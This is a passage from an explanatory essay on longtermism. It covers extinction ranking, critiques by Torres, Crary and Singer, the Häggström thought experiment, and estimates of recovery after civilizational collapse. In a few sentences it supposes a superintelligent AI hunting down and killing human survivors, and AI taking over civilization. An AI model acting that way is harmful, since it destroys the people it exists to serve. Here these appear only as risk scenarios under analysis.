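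The best reply is that risk will eventually fall, as Bostrom's figures assume. Sagan thought that many civilizations might invent technologies that could destroy them, and that some would learn to control these technologies and pass safely through a "time of perils". If humanity is in such a period, reducing the risk now could be extremely valuable.

Thorstad accepts the logic but shows that it requires the dangerous period to be short and the later risk to be very low. Suppose the risk is 20% per century for two centuries, then falls permanently to 0.1%. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth 16 centuries of human life. (His text gives 160, but his formula and table give 16; reaching 160 requires a later risk of 0.01%.) If the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, the value falls to 2.8 centuries, and if it lasts 50, to 0.1, because humanity probably won't reach safety whatever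 we do this century. For humanity to expect to last Bostrom's billion years, or ten million centuries, the later risk must be about one in ten million per century.

Sagan and Ord hope that risk will fall this far because humanity will become wiser. Thorstad replies that they say little about how this would happen or how much it would help. For example, if countries with at least 5% of the world's population started acting for everyone rather than only their own citizens, each would have reason to protect at most twenty times as many people, which is far short of the change needed.

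Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument rests on an economic model in which consumption raises existential risk and spending on safety lowers it. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so under a range of conditions a society that allocates its resources optimally drives the risk towards zero. Thorstad considers this among the best arguments available, but objects that the risks people fear most come from new technology, not consumption, and that safety research can itself be dangerous, since technology for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also deflect them towards it. Real societies may also spend far too little on safety, since each country benefits from the efforts of others. Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, find it unclear whether faster growth would reduce existential risk at all. Thorstad leaves aside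 another possible route to safety, in which advanced AI puts civilization under the control of a single entity able to manage the risks.

These objections make a permanent fall in risk uncertain, but they don't rule it out. Suppose someone thinks there is only a 1% chance that risk will fall to one in ten million per century after two dangerous centuries. If it does, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth about 160,000 centuries, so the 1% chance adds 1,600 centuries to the expected value. Thorstad's argument therefore undermines the astronomical figures only for people who are very confident that risk will stay high, or who refuse to base their conclusion on unlikely but enormous benefits.

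### How lay people rank the three outcomes

Parfit guessed that most people would disagree with him. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested this with 1,251 British participants in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They replaced Parfit's war, which kills 99% of people, with a catastrophe that kills 80%, to make recovery more plausible. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, 80% killed and 100% killed. Those who ranked them in that order then judged whether the difference was greater between the first two or the last two. Of the 213 people who did so in the basic version, 50 chose the last two.

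Other participants saw altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras, and in another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third added a reminder that humanity could have a long future if anyone survived, and a fourth described that future as better than today in every conceivable way. The researchers repeated the experiment with 855 Americans and two of the versions with 196 Oxford students. The table shows what share of the people with the expected ranking thought the step to extinction was greater.

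| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Catastrophe kills zebras | 44% | 35% | – |
| Catastrophe sterilizes people | 47% | 29% | – |
| Reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% | – |
| Long and far better future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

All the changes from the basic version were statistically significant except sterilization in the US sample. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long term. Neglect can't be the whole explanation, since half of the British participants and most of the Americans still didn't side with Parfit after the reminder. The description of a wonderful future changed more minds, but this result doesn't show which moral view participants held. They also read that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, which would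 matter as much to someone who agreed with Scheffler as to someone adding up lives.

Another sample of 71 people, who all named reducing existential risk as their most important cause, answered very differently. In the basic version, 24 of the 28 with the expected ranking thought the step to extinction was greater. They may have taken up the cause because they already held this view, or arguments like Parfit's may have persuaded them of it.

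In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) studied related attitudes but didn't repeat the three-outcome question. About two thirds of their American participants and 70% of their Chinese participants thought extinction within a century would be bad. The reasons they endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of the people dying. But when Americans ranked eight social priorities, preventing extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. In another experiment, a short course in expected-value reasoning didn't raise the priority people gave to preventing extinction. Coleman and colleagues suggest these priorities may be relatively fixed, though participants may also have failed to apply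 the lesson to extinction or already reasoned in roughly that way.

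## The charge that mass death is treated as minor

Critics who say that longtermists treat mass death as minor usually mean four things: that longtermists write callously about disasters, that they are wrong to rank extinction so far above other catastrophes, that their ranking takes money and attention away from people who are suffering now, and that someone could use it to justify killing many people for a tiny reduction in extinction risk. These claims need different kinds of evidence, and some could be true even if the others were false. For example, a writer could describe disasters compassionately and still rank them wrongly, and a dictator could use a correct ranking to justify mass killing.

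Torres makes all four claims in *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021), an essay for the magazine Current Affairs. Torres once defended longtermism in a book, but a second essay, *Against longtermism*, called it quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world. The philosopher Alice Crary is just as hostile in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023). She also attacks effective altruism, the movement that longtermism grew out of, which tries to work out how donors can do the most good.

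Peter Singer, the utilitarian philosopher who inspired much of effective altruism, makes a narrower complaint. In *The Hinge of History* (2021), he accepts that people alive today might decide whether humanity survives for billions of years. But he objects to viewing all other problems in that light, because he thinks doing so can shrink them "to almost nothing" and justify almost anything that improves our odds of survival.

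### Callous language

Torres's main evidence is the "mere ripples" and "small misstep" passages from Bostrom's early papers. Torres's Current Affairs article also quotes Bostrom's warning to altruists not to "fritter away" scarce resources on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy". Singer had already called this harsh language to use about donations that help the global poor. Crary finds a similar tone in a more recent book by William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, and calls his "best guess" that some people would survive 15 degrees of warming chillingly casual.

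Words like these can do harm even if the arguments behind them are sound. Someone whose family died in the Holocaust has good reason to resent the word "ripple", and people who get used to talking this way may start to care less about such deaths.

Avital Balwit, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, accused Torres of quoting selectively. Torres quotes Bostrom's phrase "small misstep" but omits his next sentence, which suggests that perhaps we should view both existential catastrophe and the collapse of civilization as unimaginably bad. Balwit argues that the passage presents existential catastrophe as even worse without making the collapse of civilization seem less bad. Torres answered that the omitted sentence plays almost no role in Bostrom's thinking, unlike the concept of existential risk or the maxipok rule, and that Singer had understood Bostrom's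 position the same way Torres had.

Balwit is right that the sentence is evidence about Bostrom's attitude, and anyone judging whether he is callous should see it. But Torres is right that none of Bostrom's conclusions depend on it, since maxipok and all his calculations would be the same without it.

Balwit objected to a second omission. Torres quotes Bostrom's remark that reducing existential risk should be the top four priorities, but leaves out the opening words, which restrict the remark to standard utilitarians. Balwit says Bostrom was exploring what one theory implies and isn't a consequentialist, meaning someone who judges acts only by their results. Torres replied that the criticism was of the view rather than of Bostrom, and that the case for the view relies heavily on utilitarianism anyway.

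Balwit's argument is stronger here, because leaving out the condition turns a statement about utilitarians into advice for everybody. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay about Torres's wider criticism of Silicon Valley ideologies, likewise argues that Torres rarely separates what people believe from the premises of the conversations they are having. But Bostrom goes on to recommend maxipok to altruists in general, so the condition distances him from the ranking less than Balwit suggests.

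Bostrom could rewrite all these passages more sensitively without changing any of the numbers, so rewriting them would not fix the problem if it lies in the numbers.

### Whether the ranking belittles other disasters

Torres illustrates the ranking with two buttons. The first saves a million people alive today. The second adds one millionth of a percentage point to the chance that 10^14 future people will exist. Greaves and MacAskill have written that reducing near-term extinction risk by this amount would be equivalent to saving a million lives, so Torres says they would have to flip a coin to choose between the buttons.

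Most readers will probably want to press the first button, but they could have several reasons. They might distrust such a small probability, or they might deny, as Torres does, that creating a person is as good as saving one. Torres doesn't object to concern for the distant future, and writes that we should care equally about people no matter when they exist. If the second button would certainly cure a million people of a fatal disease in a thousand years, Torres could accept a coin toss between the two buttons. Torres objects to counting people who never exist as a loss, and that objection depends on whether the person-affecting views discussed earlier are correct.

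Crary rejects the calculation at an earlier stage, because she thinks there is no coherent abstract question about whether creating more happy people is a moral gain. In her view, right action depends on just and unjust relationships between people, which a detached sum of well-being leaves out. If she is right, extinction can't be a million times worse than anything, because the multiplication is meaningless. A government dividing its budget between vaccines and flood defences would still need some way to compare disasters, though it might not need to count people who don't exist yet.

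Longtermists reply that calling one thing worse than another doesn't belittle the lesser evil. Balwit points out that someone who calls one event a genocide and another a murder isn't saying that murder is fine. This reply is correct but limited. A billion deaths are just as bad in themselves whether or not something worse could happen, and nobody needs to feel less horror at them.

The ranking becomes a problem when people use it to choose between policies. On Bostrom's Earth-only estimate, a billion lives are worth 0.00001 percentage points of existential risk, but the estimates of that risk that he calls typical differ from one another by a million times that amount. If two policies differed by a billion deaths, even a very small disagreement between experts about extinction would therefore matter more than the deaths. Greaves and MacAskill made a similar point about near-term effects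 in general, writing in a passage Torres quotes that these effects "act as little more than tie-breakers".

Balwit's analogy doesn't have this problem. Counting only deaths, a genocide that kills a million people is a million times worse than a murder, but police forces still investigate murders, partly because a detective who ignored one usually couldn't spend the time preventing genocide. In Bostrom's argument, almost any money or effort could change extinction risk slightly, and even a minute change is enough to outweigh a great many present lives. People who accept his numbers can sincerely call a billion deaths unimaginably bad and still almost never let those deaths determine their choices, except through their effects on the long-run future.

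This problem depends on the size of the ratio. If the risk of extinction stays at 20% per century, as in the example based on Thorstad's model, the last step in Parfit's comparison is only about four times worse than the first, even with immediate recovery. Someone who accepts that ratio still has to take the mass catastrophe seriously.

The same difficulty arises with individual lives. In his 2013 dissertation, Beckstead suggests that saving a life in a rich country may be substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because richer countries have more innovation and more productive workers. Torres argues that this supports white supremacy. Balwit replies that Beckstead considers the two lives equally valuable in themselves, that other things aren't equal because donations go further in poor countries, and that Beckstead gave thousands of dollars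 to fight global poverty while living on a student's income. Torres answers that a theory with this implication has gone badly wrong, even if practical considerations stop anyone from acting on it.

Beckstead's donations are good evidence that he is not personally indifferent to poor people. But if long-run effects matter vastly more than direct ones, believing that all lives have equal value in themselves has very little influence on the choice of whom to save.

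### Money and attention

Crary says that longtermism "diverts attention from current misery" and does not examine the economic and political structures behind it. Torres cites an estimate by Greaves and MacAskill that, if an additional 10^24 people could exist in the future, every $100 spent on making advanced AI safe does as much good as saving a trillion lives. No charity that distributes mosquito nets could do as much good with the same money. In a 2023 interview with Robinson, *Why Effective Altruism and “Longtermism” Are Toxic Ideologies*, Torres said that the effective altruism movement had $46.1 billion in committed funding before the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, one of its biggest funders, collapsed in 2022.

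That figure covers the whole movement, including its work on global health and farm animals. Balwit puts spending on longtermist causes alone at about $200 million a year and philanthropic spending on climate change at $5–9 billion a year, at least 25 times as much. She adds that longtermists ask where a little extra money would do the most good, and that almost all of them would want society to spend much more on climate change than it does.

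None of these figures shows whether anyone lost help because of the ranking. Suppose a foundation gives $100 million to malaria charities one year, then $120 million to malaria charities and $80 million to research on extinction risks the next. The malaria charities' share has fallen from 100% to 60%, but they receive $20 million more. The ranking has diverted money from malaria if the foundation would otherwise have given the charities that $80 million too, but not if it would have left the money in the stock market.

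To show diversion, a researcher would need to know what donors planned before they came across longtermism, or to compare them with similar donors who never did. Attention is easier to study by experiment. Some participants could read Bostrom's argument and others an unrelated text, and then everyone could divide real money between charities. In the closest study so far, Coleman and colleagues tested a course in expected-value reasoning and found that it didn't make people give extinction a higher priority, which is slight evidence against the charge. But their participants were members of the public, and a few wealthy donors or officials could divert far more money.

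Crary's complaint about structures would be harder to test. She thinks effective altruists and longtermists neglect movements for social change because they evaluate actions with abstract measures of well-being, which hide the history behind injustice. Testing this would require estimating what those movements would have achieved with more support. Torres told Robinson that a number of longtermists do donate to relieve global poverty, and that the worry is about what the ideology implies.

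Proving that money was diverted from other causes wouldn't settle whether diverting it was wrong. If Bostrom's ranking is correct and the money does reduce extinction risk, donors should move it from other causes. Singer doesn't object to large spending on extinction risk. *¿Sobreviviremos los próximos 100 años?* (Singer, 2024), a later column that appeared in Spanish, discusses Ord's suggestion that the world should spend 1% of its GDP on the problem. This would be a thousand times what Ord estimated that governments were spending in 2020, and Singer says it would be hard to argue that it is too much.

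In 2021, Singer advised choosing methods that also help people living now and in the near future. He thought that helping people escape poverty and get an education was as likely to improve humanity's prospects as almost anything else. If everyone followed this advice, the interests of present and future people would conflict much less. But Singer gives no evidence that education reduces extinction risk as effectively as work on dangerous pathogens, for example. If it doesn't, donors still have to choose between helping people now and doing more to reduce extinction risk.

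### Killing some people to protect the rest

The most serious charge is that the argument could justify atrocities. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who is broadly sympathetic to longtermism, gave an example that Torres often cites. The CIA tells the US president that a lunatic somewhere in Germany is building a weapon to wipe out humanity, with a one-in-a-million chance of success. Nobody knows who or where he is. A president who took Bostrom's calculation literally might decide to kill everyone in Germany with nuclear weapons. The reasoning would go like this:

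1. If humanity survives, 10^16 people will live in the future, and each of them counts as much as a person alive now.
2. Raising the chance of survival by one in a million is therefore worth 10 billion lives.
3. The right act is always the one with the highest expected value.
4. Germany has about 84 million people, so if there is no better way to remove the risk, it is right to kill them.

The same reasoning would allow a leader to kill a million people to reduce risk by just over one in ten billion. Nobody can measure such a small change, so a dictator could claim that some group posed a risk of this size and nobody could prove him wrong.

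Bostrom doesn't draw this conclusion, and the limits he puts on maxipok conflict with the third step. Torres still writes that in Bostrom's example the right thing is "obviously" to sacrifice billions of living people. That goes beyond what Bostrom wrote, although he does accept pre-emptive force in an extreme case.

Singer is more careful, saying he isn't suggesting that anyone who now holds these ideas would accept atrocities. But he adds that Marx never imagined a regime would terrorize people in his name, and that Lenin and Stalin used his vision of communism to justify their crimes. He also points to the Nazis' vision of a thousand-year Reich. Balwit's defence relies partly on the good character of today's longtermists, and Singer's comparison is a reason not to rely on it.

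Singer's historical comparison doesn't show how often grand goals lead to violence, since he lists only movements that became violent. One reader replied that the argument proves too much, because someone could also use Singer's own concern for billions of suffering farm animals to justify terrible acts. This is a fair reply to the comparison, but it doesn't answer Häggström, whose president follows the calculation exactly rather than misusing it.

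A practical objection is that attacking Germany might start a wider nuclear war. If this raised the risk of extinction by more than one in a million, the calculation would no longer justify the attack. The same is probably true of most real atrocities, which tend to make the world less stable. But this objection makes the wrongness of killing 84 million people depend on side effects. If the president could kill them secretly and without further consequences, the calculation would still justify it.

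Side constraints rule out the attack more directly. A side constraint is a moral limit, such as a ban on killing innocent people, that applies even when breaking it would produce a better outcome. Someone who accepts such a limit can believe all of Bostrom's claims about value and still refuse to kill anyone. Torres acknowledges in Current Affairs that some longtermists have proposed constraints. Crary accepts that some oppose violence but says they offer "frighteningly few safeguards".

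Constraints against killing have gaps. Many people who accept them make an exception when the stakes are high enough, and 10 billion expected lives might seem high enough to almost anyone. To rule out killing for that reason, the constraint has to be absolute, or the exception has to require near certainty that the killing would prevent a disaster. A ban on killing also doesn't cover failing to help. A government that let a million people starve so that it could spend the food budget on preventing extinction would not have broken the ban.

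Balwit also appeals to moral uncertainty, the idea that people who aren't sure which moral theory is correct should take several into account. How much this helps depends on how they combine the theories. Suppose the president is 1% confident in Bostrom's premises and 99% confident in a view that counts only present deaths. If he weights each theory's verdict by his confidence in it, the attack gains about 99 million lives on the first view and loses about 83 million on the second, for a net gain of about 16 million. The theory with the larger numbers determines the result even though he almost entirely disbelieves it. Moral uncertainty prevents this only if he limits the influence of such theories, for example by giving each theory votes in proportion to his confidence in it. He would then reject the attack by 99 votes to 1.

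We could also refuse to let tiny probabilities of enormous benefits decide what to do. Philosophers call the opposite attitude fanaticism, and Balwit notes that Bostrom was one of the first writers in this field to warn against following expected value alone. But if we ignore every probability below one in a million, whether an action counts can depend on how we group it with others. A thousand actions that each reduce extinction risk by one in a billion would be ignored if we considered them one at a time, but would count if we considered them together, because they add up to one in a million.

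This refusal removes the argument for massacres, but it also removes Bostrom's case for minute reductions in existential risk. Longtermists would then need to show that the risks are substantial and that people can reduce them by more than a minute amount. Holden Karnofsky, whose writing prompted Singer's column, takes roughly this position on his blog, Cold Takes. He feels conflicted about the argument from astronomical numbers, but thinks that some risks, such as those from advanced AI, are so large and neglected that they would deserve attention even on much lower estimates of how many people they might affect.

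Expected-value reasoning can still justify harm when the probabilities are larger. If a violent act would reduce the chance of extinction from 10% to 9%, it would save an expected 80 million of the 8 billion people now alive, without counting anyone in the future. A president who always chose the highest expected value would be willing to kill up to 80 million people to achieve that reduction. A firm rule against killing innocent people would stop him, but rejecting longtermism would not.

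## The chance of recovery after a collapse

Parfit's ranking depends on how likely the survivors of a mass catastrophe are to recover. A short formula shows how much that chance matters:

loss = D + V × [e + (1 − e) × (1 − r)]

D is the direct harm, and V is the expected value of the future if the catastrophe doesn't happen. The chance that the catastrophe kills everyone is e, and r is the chance of recovery if anyone survives. The part in brackets is the total chance of losing the future, either because everyone dies or because the survivors never recover. For simplicity, the formula assumes that recovery restores all of V and that failure to recover loses all of it.

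Suppose there is a 5% chance this century of a catastrophe that kills 4 billion people and certainly leaves survivors. If the chance of recovery, r, is 98%, the chance that the catastrophe happens and humanity never recovers is 5% × 2%, or 0.1%. This is the same long-run risk as a 0.1% chance of extinction. But the expected number of direct deaths is far higher, at 200 million (5% of 4 billion) compared with 8 million for extinction (0.1% of 8 billion).

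| Chance that survivors recover | Long-run risk from a 5% chance of mass catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.005% |
| 98% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 4.5% |

The views of people who have thought about the question differ as much as the top and bottom rows do. In 80,000 Hours' *#72*, a 2020 podcast interview, Toby Ord said that some put the chance of recovery at 99.9% and others at about 10%, and that there is very little information on the topic. The long-run risk in the bottom row is 900 times that in the top row.

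The 99% war kills about 7.9 billion people. Whether a small chance of never recovering would cause an expected loss of future lives larger than that death toll depends on V. On Bostrom's Earth-only estimate of 10^16 future lives, even a one-in-a-million chance is enough, since the expected loss is 10 billion lives. If extinction risk stays at 20% per century, as in the earlier example, the expected number of future lives is only 32 billion, and the chance of never recovering has to be about 25%.

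### Ord's estimate for nuclear war

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord breaks his 0.1% estimate for nuclear war into a 5% chance of a full-scale war and a 2% chance that such a war would end humanity's potential. The 2% covers both extinction and failure to recover, so it is the whole bracketed term in the formula. If he thinks extinction is practically impossible, r is 98%. If extinction accounts for half of the 2%, r is about 99%.

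He had expected the risk to be higher before he researched his book, but he found that the scientists now working on nuclear winter don't suggest it could kill everyone. People in places like New Zealand could fish, and he saw no clear reason why industrial society would collapse there. Most of his remaining concern is about dangers nobody has thought of yet, since nuclear weapons had existed for 38 years before anyone proposed nuclear winter. A future arms race could also produce far larger arsenals than today's. He didn't base the 2% on a study of how societies rebuild.

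So the 2% mostly reflects doubt about whether scientists have understood nuclear war, and is weak evidence about how well survivors would rebuild. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning that his numbers are only meant to show the right order of magnitude.

Ord also defines collapse strictly, as civilization disappearing everywhere, as if the world had gone back 15,000 years. He finds it very hard to see how nuclear war could do that. He contrasts his definition with the approach of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation whose researchers have worried more about the world losing its industry, which would take a smaller disaster. Ord accepts that smaller collapses could be the greater danger if they are sufficiently more likely, even though survivors would have less to rebuild.

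### Beckstead's argument for a dual focus

In his GiveWell post, Beckstead argues for a dual focus on mass catastrophes and extinction in the following steps:

1. For almost every known danger, with the possible exception of advanced AI, an event that kills hundreds of millions of people is much more likely than extinction.
2. The scientific, technological and social progress of the last few centuries has no historical parallel, and its causes are poorly understood.
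3. Since that progress began, humanity has had almost no experience of catastrophes this severe.
4. There is therefore some chance that civilization would not fully recover from one, although recovery is significantly more likely than not.
5. Multiplying the probabilities, the total long-run risk from mass catastrophes is roughly as large as the total risk from extinction events.
6. So there is no clear case for working only on extinction events.

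Beckstead doesn't put numbers on these steps. The fifth depends on the first and fourth together. If mass catastrophes are 50 times as likely as extinction events, a 2% chance of permanent failure makes the two risks equal. If they are only five times as likely, the chance of failure has to be 20% for the risks to be equal.

Beckstead asked historians whether progress was inevitable, and they disagreed. David Christian thought that some general features of industrialization, such as the use of fossil fuels, were bound to appear once a species could pass large amounts of knowledge from one generation to the next, though he added that many historians distrust claims like this. Joel Mokyr thought the Industrial Revolution required an unusual scientific culture that arose in Europe, and that without it nobody would ever have developed computers, antibiotics or nuclear reactors. A collapse is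 more like a delay if Christian is right, but if Mokyr is right, one that destroyed this culture could end technological progress for good.

Beckstead compares humanity to someone who is looking after a sapling but hardly knows how saplings work. The sapling might survive losing 40% of its branches, but its owner couldn't be confident that it would still become a great redwood.

He also describes how a collapse could become permanent. Much scientific skill is tacit, so students learn it by working with experienced researchers, not from books. Only a few regions are strong in innovative science, so a catastrophe that hit them especially hard could stall research for decades or end it. During a long stall, another disaster might kill the survivors, or they might use up the remaining fossil fuels before finding a replacement. Even if technology recovered, the catastrophe could leave behind worse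 values and governments.

Some people think a catastrophe might improve humanity's prospects by frightening the survivors into preparing for worse ones. Beckstead replies that such lessons tend to be narrow. People still cite the 1918 influenza when they argue for protection against pandemics, but it did little to prepare anyone for nuclear weapons. Others suggest that a setback to industry would give society more time to mature before it developed dangerous technologies. Beckstead thinks a catastrophe would be at least as likely to damage the institutions that have to mature, though he admits he would find this judgement hard to justify formally.

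For the opposing view, Beckstead quotes Luke Muehlhauser, who had run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Muehlhauser argued that AI may be the most urgent existential risk because it is more likely than other dangers to cause a full existential catastrophe rather than a "merely billions dead" one. He reasoned that enough people could survive a nuclear war or a pandemic to preserve the species, for example in bunkers stocked with food and medicine, but a superintelligent machine could search for the survivors and kill them.

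This is a good argument that e is larger for AI than for nuclear war, but it provides much less evidence about r. A few thousand people leaving a bunker would have kept humanity from extinction, but they would still have to grow food, raise children and eventually rebuild science and industry. Muehlhauser's conclusion holds only if they would probably succeed.

### Total risk and the value of extra effort

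Carl Shulman pointed out in a comment on the GiveWell post that even if mass catastrophes and extinction events carry equal long-run risk, the next dollar may do more good against one than the other. He agreed with Beckstead about total risk, but noted that most institutions give extinction no extra priority and that some of the worst scenarios have almost no scientific literature. There might therefore be cheap ways to reduce extinction risk that nobody has tried.

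For example, suppose that pandemics that leave survivors and pandemics that kill everyone each carry a long-run risk of 0.1%. Health agencies already spend billions of dollars on the first kind, so another $10 million might remove one ten-thousandth of its risk. If hardly anyone works on the second kind, the same money might remove one hundredth of its risk and do 100 times as much for the long-run future.

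Beckstead replied that mass catastrophes are generally about as neglected as extinction events. Engineered pandemics and deliberate changes to the climate, for instance, received very limited attention both as extinction risks and as risks of mass catastrophe. He thought Shulman's point was strongest for shelters that could help humanity recover from what would otherwise be extinction, though Beckstead's own earlier research had found limited room for extra work on them. Shulman accepted that neglect was only one of several factors. Neither gave figures for what extra spending would achieve, so their exchange doesn't settle where additional money should go.

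Shulman also pointed out that the comparison works differently for AI, because an AI disaster could kill all humans and leave a technological civilization of machines behind. The long-run loss would then depend on how much less valuable that civilization was than the one humans might have built.

### Whether enough people would survive

Luisa Rodriguez made one of the most detailed attempts to estimate these chances, in two studies funded by the Forethought Foundation. Her *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction (within decades)?* is about e. She asks whether the survivors of each of three catastrophes would die out within about a generation.

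| Share of people killed | Survivors at first | Other damage | Extinction within a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Major infrastructure damage, severe climate change | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive infrastructure damage, temporary climate change | Fairly unlikely |

A real nuclear war might fall between the first two rows. Luke Kemp's *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* cites estimates that a full-scale war could cause more than 5 billion casualties. Even if all of them died, around 3 billion people would be left.

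Rodriguez expects many more deaths after the initial disaster if food, water and power systems fail. In the first case, she thinks people would fight over supplies, and what remained would keep a smaller number alive for one to ten years while they learned to farm, hunt and gather. She thinks several tens of millions would survive indefinitely. In the third case, she thinks the population would probably fall to tens of thousands. Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not when the number of initial survivors is below a threshold somewhere between 8,000 and 80,000.

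Survivors of a collapse may not know how to feed themselves. Rodriguez cites the Franklin Expedition, whose more than 100 fit and well-equipped explorers died in the Arctic because they couldn't hunt as the local Inuit did. But she also notes that 1 to 2 billion people are subsistence farmers who already know how to grow their own food.

Her main reason for optimism is that survivors would live in many separate groups, and only one group has to last. Suppose 8 million survivors form 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is:

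0.99^800 ≈ 0.0003, or about 1 in 3,000

With 80 groups of 100,000 people, each still having a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that all of them die out rises to 45%. Rodriguez finds it implausible that groups this large would be so likely to die out.

She acknowledges that the assumption of independence makes a big difference. A drought in Peru wouldn't harm farmers in Kenya, but a decade of darkness or a new disease could affect everyone. If there were a 5% chance of a threat that no group could survive, the chance of extinction would be at least 5% no matter how many groups there were. Her evidence is also thin in places. She reports spending 5 to 10 hours on the section about how people would survive without food, water and power systems, using popular books, newspaper articles and expert interviews.

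Humans lived without modern technology for hundreds of thousands of years in very different climates, and a catastrophe would have to kill nearly everyone before a shortage of survivors became the main problem. For most mass catastrophes, the long-run risk therefore depends much more on r than on e.

### Whether industry would return

In her second study, Rodriguez examines whether survivors who had lost both agriculture and industry would ever regain them. She wrote it in 2019 and 2020 and released it more than two years later as an incomplete draft. She warned that parts were probably substantially wrong and said she had come to consider permanent stagnation somewhat more likely.

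Agriculture is the easier part of recovery. People in several regions invented it separately after the climate stabilized about 11,700 years ago, so Rodriguez expects survivors to start farming again within years if the climate allows. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord similarly says that a 10% chance of civilization returning is implausibly low, because it arose independently more than five times.

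Industrialization began independently only once, in eighteenth-century Britain. This may be because it needs a rare combination of conditions, but we would expect only one independent start even if the conditions were common. The world was already so connected that other countries could copy Britain before they had time to industrialize on their own.

Some historians think the Roman Empire and China under the Northern Song dynasty came close to industrializing. Northern Song China had blast furnaces, printing and water-powered textile machinery. Growth stopped in both places. Some scholars blame bad luck, and others think something essential was missing, such as cheap coal or a culture that rewarded invention.

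Rodriguez takes 10,000 years as her best guess for the average time between the start of farming and an industrial revolution. If Britain was very lucky, so that industry would have appeared this early in only 10% of possible histories, the average is about 90,000 years. She then estimates how much faster survivors could do it, by multiplying several guesses together:

| Influence on the speed of recovery | Multiplier |
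|---|---|
| Leftover machines and materials, minus depleted resources | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Surviving knowledge | 1.1 to 2 |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5 to 10 |
| Possible hostility to technology | 0.9 to 1 |

Together these make recovery about 3 to 90 times as fast, so it would take 100 to 3,700 years on her main estimate and 1,000 to 33,000 years on the pessimistic one. Institutions and values have by far the largest effect, and she calls that part very speculative. Without it, her main estimate is about 1,100 to 18,000 years.

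To turn these times into a chance of recovery, Rodriguez compares them with how long humanity could expect to survive natural dangers. If recovery and extinction each have a constant chance of happening every year, the chance that recovery comes first is:

average time to extinction ÷ (average time to extinction + average time to recovery)

The survival record of the genus *Homo* suggests that the natural risk of extinction is below 1 in 870,000 per year. If the risk is at that limit and recovery takes 3,700 years, the chance of recovery is 870,000 ÷ 873,700, or 99.6%. Across all the recovery times considered, the chance ranges from 97% to 99.99%.

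Changing the speed of recovery barely affects this result. Even if recovery took 18,000 years, the survivors' chance of achieving it would be about 98%, because natural extinction is so rare. The assumption that nothing else could permanently stop them matters much more. If they also faced a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of some other fatal or irreversible setback, such as a war fought with leftover weapons, their chance of recovery with a recovery time of 3,700 years would fall from 99.6% to about 73%.

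Ord is sceptical of arguments that need two disasters in a row, because two independent 1 in 100 events have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of both happening. But one disaster often causes another. Colin Rust, a commenter on the GiveWell post, gave the example of the First World War, which arguably caused or worsened both the 1918 influenza and the Second World War. A collapse that lasted thousands of years would also leave plenty of time for an unrelated disaster.

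### Coal, climate and books

A common worry is that earlier generations have already used the fossil fuels that were easiest to extract. Rodriguez thinks enough remains for at least one more industrial revolution. In 2018, the North Antelope Rochelle Mine, a surface mine in the United States, produced about 100 million tons of coal, twice as much as all of Great Britain produced in 1850. Survivors could reach this coal without advanced machinery, and they could also make charcoal from wood. But only survivors who live near the mine or can transport its coal could use it, and the later a collapse happens, the less coal the mine will contain.

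In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill says he thinks humanity would probably recover even from losing 99% of its population, though it could take centuries. He puts the chance of recovery at roughly 95% if survivors have accessible coal and 90% if they don't. On these figures, burning the remaining accessible coal would double the risk that a future collapse is permanent, from roughly 5% to 10%.

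MacAskill is less worried about climate change. Crooked Timber's *On MacAskill's What We Owe the Future, Part 1* (2022) quotes a passage in which he finds it hard to see how even disastrous warming in the tropics could lead directly to the collapse of civilization, since richer countries could adapt and farmers could use land in the far north that is now frozen. But extreme warming is the main reason Rodriguez has become more pessimistic about recovery. She fears that it could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and that temperatures wouldn't return to today's levels for hundreds of thousands of years.

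These positions are compatible because a rich country can breed new crops, build irrigation systems and import food, while survivors who have lost their industry can do much less. Climate change might therefore be unlikely to cause a collapse but still make it harder to recover from one caused by something else. If climate change delayed recovery by 300,000 years, Rodriguez's method would give a 74% chance of success.

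Survivors would have a great advantage over earlier societies because they could read about what they had lost. Rodriguez counts 2.6 million libraries worldwide, including about 80,000 in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. Books there could last for centuries and teach people about germs, crop rotation and basic chemistry. Survivors could also melt down scrap metal and copy old tools. The first precise metal screws took two or three centuries of gradual improvement, but a survivor who found one could use it to make more.

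Having something to copy isn't always enough to preserve a skill. Europeans could see the Pantheon and the Colosseum throughout the Middle Ages, yet by Rodriguez's account people mostly lost the ability to build with concrete until 1824. Islanders in Vanuatu forgot how to make seaworthy canoes. Small populations are especially likely to lose skills, because most students end up slightly worse than their teachers and a small population has few exceptional students to make up for it. Books reduce this danger for practical knowledge, such as how to make soap, but help less with the tacit skills that Beckstead thinks science depends on.

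### What past collapses can show

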